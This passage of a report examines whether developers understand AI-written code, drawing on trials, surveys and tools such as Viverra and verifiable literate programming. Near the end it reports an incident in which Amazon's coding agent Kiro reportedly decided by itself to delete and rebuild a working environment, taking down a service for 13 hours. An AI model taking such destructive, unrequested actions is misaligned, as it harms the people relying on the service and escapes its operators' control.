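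Other vendors report similar findings. Help Net Security's *AI-generated code risks reach security, legal, and compliance teams* (2026) describes a survey by Flux in which nearly a third of engineering leaders said they couldn't keep up with the weekly changes to their code. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, found that most teams often release AI-written code without checking it line by line, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026). The practice is clearly common, but I wouldn't rely on any of these surveys for an exact figure.

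Independent evidence is more limited. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports interviews with 33 people who had just programmed with an AI chatbot. Ten said they had checked the chatbot's code only superficially, and one of the ten had stopped checking as soon as the tests passed.

### Testing developers on what they know

Shen and Tamkin ran a randomized trial for Anthropic in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, some with AI help and some without. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 17 per cent lower and didn't finish the work significantly faster, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average developer who learned without AI would have beaten about three-quarters of the AI group.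 Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

Screen recordings suggested that developers kept most of what they learned if they used the AI to help them think, but lost most of it if they had the AI do the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the developers chose how to use the AI. The keener ones may have asked more questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway.

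*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 54 computer science students understood their own programs, which is different from learning a library. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. The study compared an AI agent that edited their code directly with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so the chatbot's users had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students did not know that a test would follow.

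The people who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given change would do. They could inspect every edit and read the agent's summaries, so their job was much like a code reviewer's, and they learned less from it than the others learned from writing the code.

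All the students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent earlier did slightly better. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the better code they started with, because the advantage reversed when they compared students whose first versions were equally good. That comparison is hard to interpret, because a student who got as far with the chatbot as others did with the agent was probably more able or more determined, and a short quiz on background knowledge can't fully correct for this.

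*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a simpler test. Immediately after a programming session, 22 of 26 students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 14 of 29 who had used it. At a later test, 12 of the 29 couldn't recall any line, compared with one of the 26. This is weaker evidence about understanding, because someone can forget every line of a program and still know how it works.

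Oertel and colleagues tested something closer to maintenance. They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each person solved one by hand and one with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The experimenters then planted four faults in each of the person's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The participants, who hadn't expected this, had to find the faults.

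| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5 per cent | 80 per cent | 66.9 per cent |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per fault found, adjusted for differences between people and tasks | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of these faults that people noticed from memory | 59.3 per cent | 34.3 per cent | |

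Using AI cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, while the later search for faults took 30 seconds longer. At that rate, people could search the code about 20 times before they used up the time they had saved. But they would miss about one extra fault in every three searches, and a single missed fault can take far more than ten minutes to deal with.

The difference between handwritten and AI-written code was only just statistically significant, and much of it may come from memory, which fades. After a year, developers might find their own handwritten code nearly as unfamiliar as a stranger's. But someone who reviews a colleague's AI-written change hasn't even written the prompts. That reviewer is closer to the people who had never seen the code, who found only two-thirds of the faults.

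Smaller studies that Oertel and colleagues cite have less clear results. One with 21 people found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference. The AI models used in these experiments also matter. Oertel and colleagues ran a fairly small model locally, and Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which newer models have long surpassed. A better model might write code that is easier to follow, or it might need so little correction that its users learn even less.

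None of these experiments followed a team over months, but Storey's account of the students who could no longer explain their own system does. She lists several warning signs: people hesitate to make changes, depend on what one or two colleagues know, or begin to treat the system as a black box. However, her account covers only one team, with no comparison group, and she doesn't say how much of the code AI tools had written. It is better evidence that losing a shared understanding can stop a project than that AI causes the loss.

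### Reviewers who think they understand

A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand soon finds out whether they understand it, because if they don't, the change usually doesn't work. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that AI removes this test. The reviewer receives a change that already passes the automated tests, and can approve it without understanding it. The value of the review then depends on how well reviewers judge their own understanding.

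Spinellis gives several reasons to think that programmers misjudge how well they understand code. People with little skill at a task tend to overestimate themselves, because they need the same skill to recognize their mistakes, so junior programmers are most at risk. Keil found that people overrate their understanding of how things such as helicopters work more than they overrate their knowledge of facts. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, accepting wrong suggestions and overlooking what the system has left out, such as code to handle an error.

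A language model builds its output from likely continuations, so even its faulty code tends to look plausible and is less likely than a tired programmer's mistake to strike a colleague as odd. In Sonar's survey, 61 per cent of developers agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, according to ITPro.

Christian Kästner, who teaches software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told LeadDev that he had asked his students to fix a security hole in an AI agent. A coding assistant proposed a two-phase confirmation procedure that sounded robust but didn't work at all. About 80 per cent of the students lost points because they believed it would work.

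Balepur and colleagues found another sign that you can no longer tell from working code who understands it. Among students who used a chatbot, those with more background knowledge wrote better first versions. Among students who used an agent, background knowledge made no clear difference to the first version, but it still predicted how well they understood the result.

Oertel and colleagues provide some evidence against Spinellis. They asked participants to rate their understanding of their programs from 1 to 5 before searching for faults. Each extra point was associated with about 20 per cent less time per fault, so the ratings were informative. But ratings can rank people correctly and still be too high. For the AI-written program, 27 of 33 people gave themselves a 4 or a 5, yet participants missed a fifth of its faults on average. They had also written the prompts and got the code to work,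 unlike a reviewer of somebody else's change.

Spinellis draws on general psychology rather than experiments on code review, so the size of the effect is unknown. Reviewers can guard against it by predicting what a change will do and then running the code, as described earlier. This partly restores the test that programmers faced when they made the change themselves.

### Adding explanations that a machine has checked

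Some researchers try to make AI-written code easier to understand. *VIVERRA* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes Viverra, a system in which an AI model writes a C program together with assertions about what should be true at particular points. Model checkers then test the assertions on a reduced version of the program in which no loop runs more than five times. The user sees the assertions that pass as English comments beside the code.

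For a program that sorts a list by swapping neighbours, one assertion is that the list is in order at the end. This is exactly what a user wants to know. Another is supposed to show that the program counts its swaps correctly:

```
*total_swaps = local_total_swaps;
assert(*total_swaps == local_total_swaps)
```

The program copies a number and then checks that the copy matches. The assertion would still be true if the program did not count any swaps, so a reader who saw that the program was "verified" would learn almost nothing.

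Wu and colleagues tested the comments with ten multiple-choice questions. At least 20 crowdworkers answered each question with the comments and at least 20 others answered it without them, completing 400 tasks in all. The comments improved accuracy on eight of the ten questions. On one, about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy rose from 40 to 100 per cent.

But each question was about something stated in a verified assertion, so people could find the answer in a comment without following the code. The study shows that crowdworkers with a few minutes can use such comments, but not that the comments help developers find a fault or make a safe change, which would be closer to understanding. The reduced loops are another weakness, because the check could miss a fault that appears only with large inputs, like the one in binary search. Wu and colleagues also warn that a few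 verified statements may lead people to believe the whole program is correct.

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to help people who can't read code at all. Literate programming is Donald Knuth's idea that programmers should write programs for people to read, mixing explanation with code. The tool instead starts with finished Python code and translates it into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, because an AI-written summary might leave out the detail that is wrong. An AI model then compares the English with the original request and asks the user about lines that may not match.

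An initial study of 394 faults in programs by two AI models found that people could recognize more than four-fifths of them from the English version. Nearly half of these arose because the request had left something open. For example, a program might silently drop records that the user wanted to keep. With the tool, the share of programs that passed the benchmark tests rose from 29–73 per cent to 65–94 per cent, depending on the setting. Most of the remaining kinds of fault involved details of Python and its libraries, which the tool leaves to automatic checks.

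Translating the code for the user is a promising way to find out whether a program does what the user wants. It gives the user less of what Naur called a theory, which includes the reasons for a design. A translation can't supply a reason that nobody recorded in the code or the request.

### Asking the model instead

Perhaps nobody needs to hold the theory of a program in their head any more. If an AI model can explain the program whenever a question comes up, and rewrite it if necessary, people can look up how the code works instead of remembering it. The software consultant Justin Megawarne told LeadDev that most people didn't understand their codebases even before AI. If he is right, the loss may be smaller than critics suggest.

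Some evidence supports this view. Developers in Sonar's survey rated explaining code among the things AI does best. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised the unaided test scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write for them lost their gains when they worked alone. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

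Explanations on demand can therefore help people who ask for them and think about the answers. But these tests measured learning, and the claim that nobody needs to understand the code is stronger. It holds only if AI agents can maintain software well even when the people in charge can't tell a good explanation from a bad one, as Kästner's students couldn't when they had a confident explanation.

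The Bun port is the best example in this report of agents handling a large codebase, but Bun's creator supervised it, so somebody did hold the theory. Other evidence is less encouraging. Sonar concluded from its survey that, as of January 2026, AI was a better "explainer" than "maintainer". Six of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed described repeatedly pasting an error message into a chatbot, receiving new code and getting another error. Wang and colleagues found that agents' changes on SWE-bench Verified were consistently longer than the projects' own solutions, even as success rates rose. If agents keep adding more code than a task needs, people and agents will have more to read the next time.

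Reports of failures in use are harder to interpret. Checksum (2026), which sells automated testing, surveyed 105 engineering leaders. In the previous 90 days, 61 per cent had released AI-generated code that caused an incident, and 74 per cent had at some point withdrawn such code because it failed in a way their unit tests had missed. The survey gives no figure for human-written code, so these results may only mean that AI now writes a lot of code. New Relic reported nearly twice as many critical failures in AI-generated code as in reviewed human code, but Flux's respondents were evenly divided on whether AI leads to more faults or fewer.

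None of these surveys compares how quickly teams repaired code they understood with how quickly they repaired code they didn't. That comparison would be the most direct evidence in the dispute. TestMu AI found that only 13 per cent of teams have a plan for AI errors, which suggests that many would have to improvise.

LeadDev describes an incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly tried to fix an infrastructure problem by deleting and rebuilding an entire working environment, which took down a cost-reporting service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed badly configured access controls, while insiders said the agent had made the decision by itself. Both can be true, since the controls may have let the agent carry out its decision. LeadDev adds that such incidents are very hard to diagnose when nobody fully understands the code. That is plausible, but its account doesn't show that ignorance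 of the code prolonged this outage.

Even a perfect reader of code also can't recover the reason for a decision if nobody recorded it. Suppose a shop's program gives up on a payment after three failed attempts, because the bank blocks any shop that tries a fourth time. If nobody wrote down the bank's rule, an AI model can explain what the limit is but not why it exists. When someone asks the model to make payments more reliable, it may raise the limit to five. A developer who remembered the rule would object, but the tests would pass because they don't include the real bank.

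A one-line comment about the bank would have protected the shop just as well, and would have remained after the developer left. The example therefore supports recording reasons as much as keeping them in someone's head. Storey (2026), in *cognitive debt revisited*, thinks AI might help teams record their intentions and maintain a shared theory of their software, but considers how they will do so an open question. Somebody still has to know which reasons matter, and developers who never worked through the code may not realize there was a decision to record.
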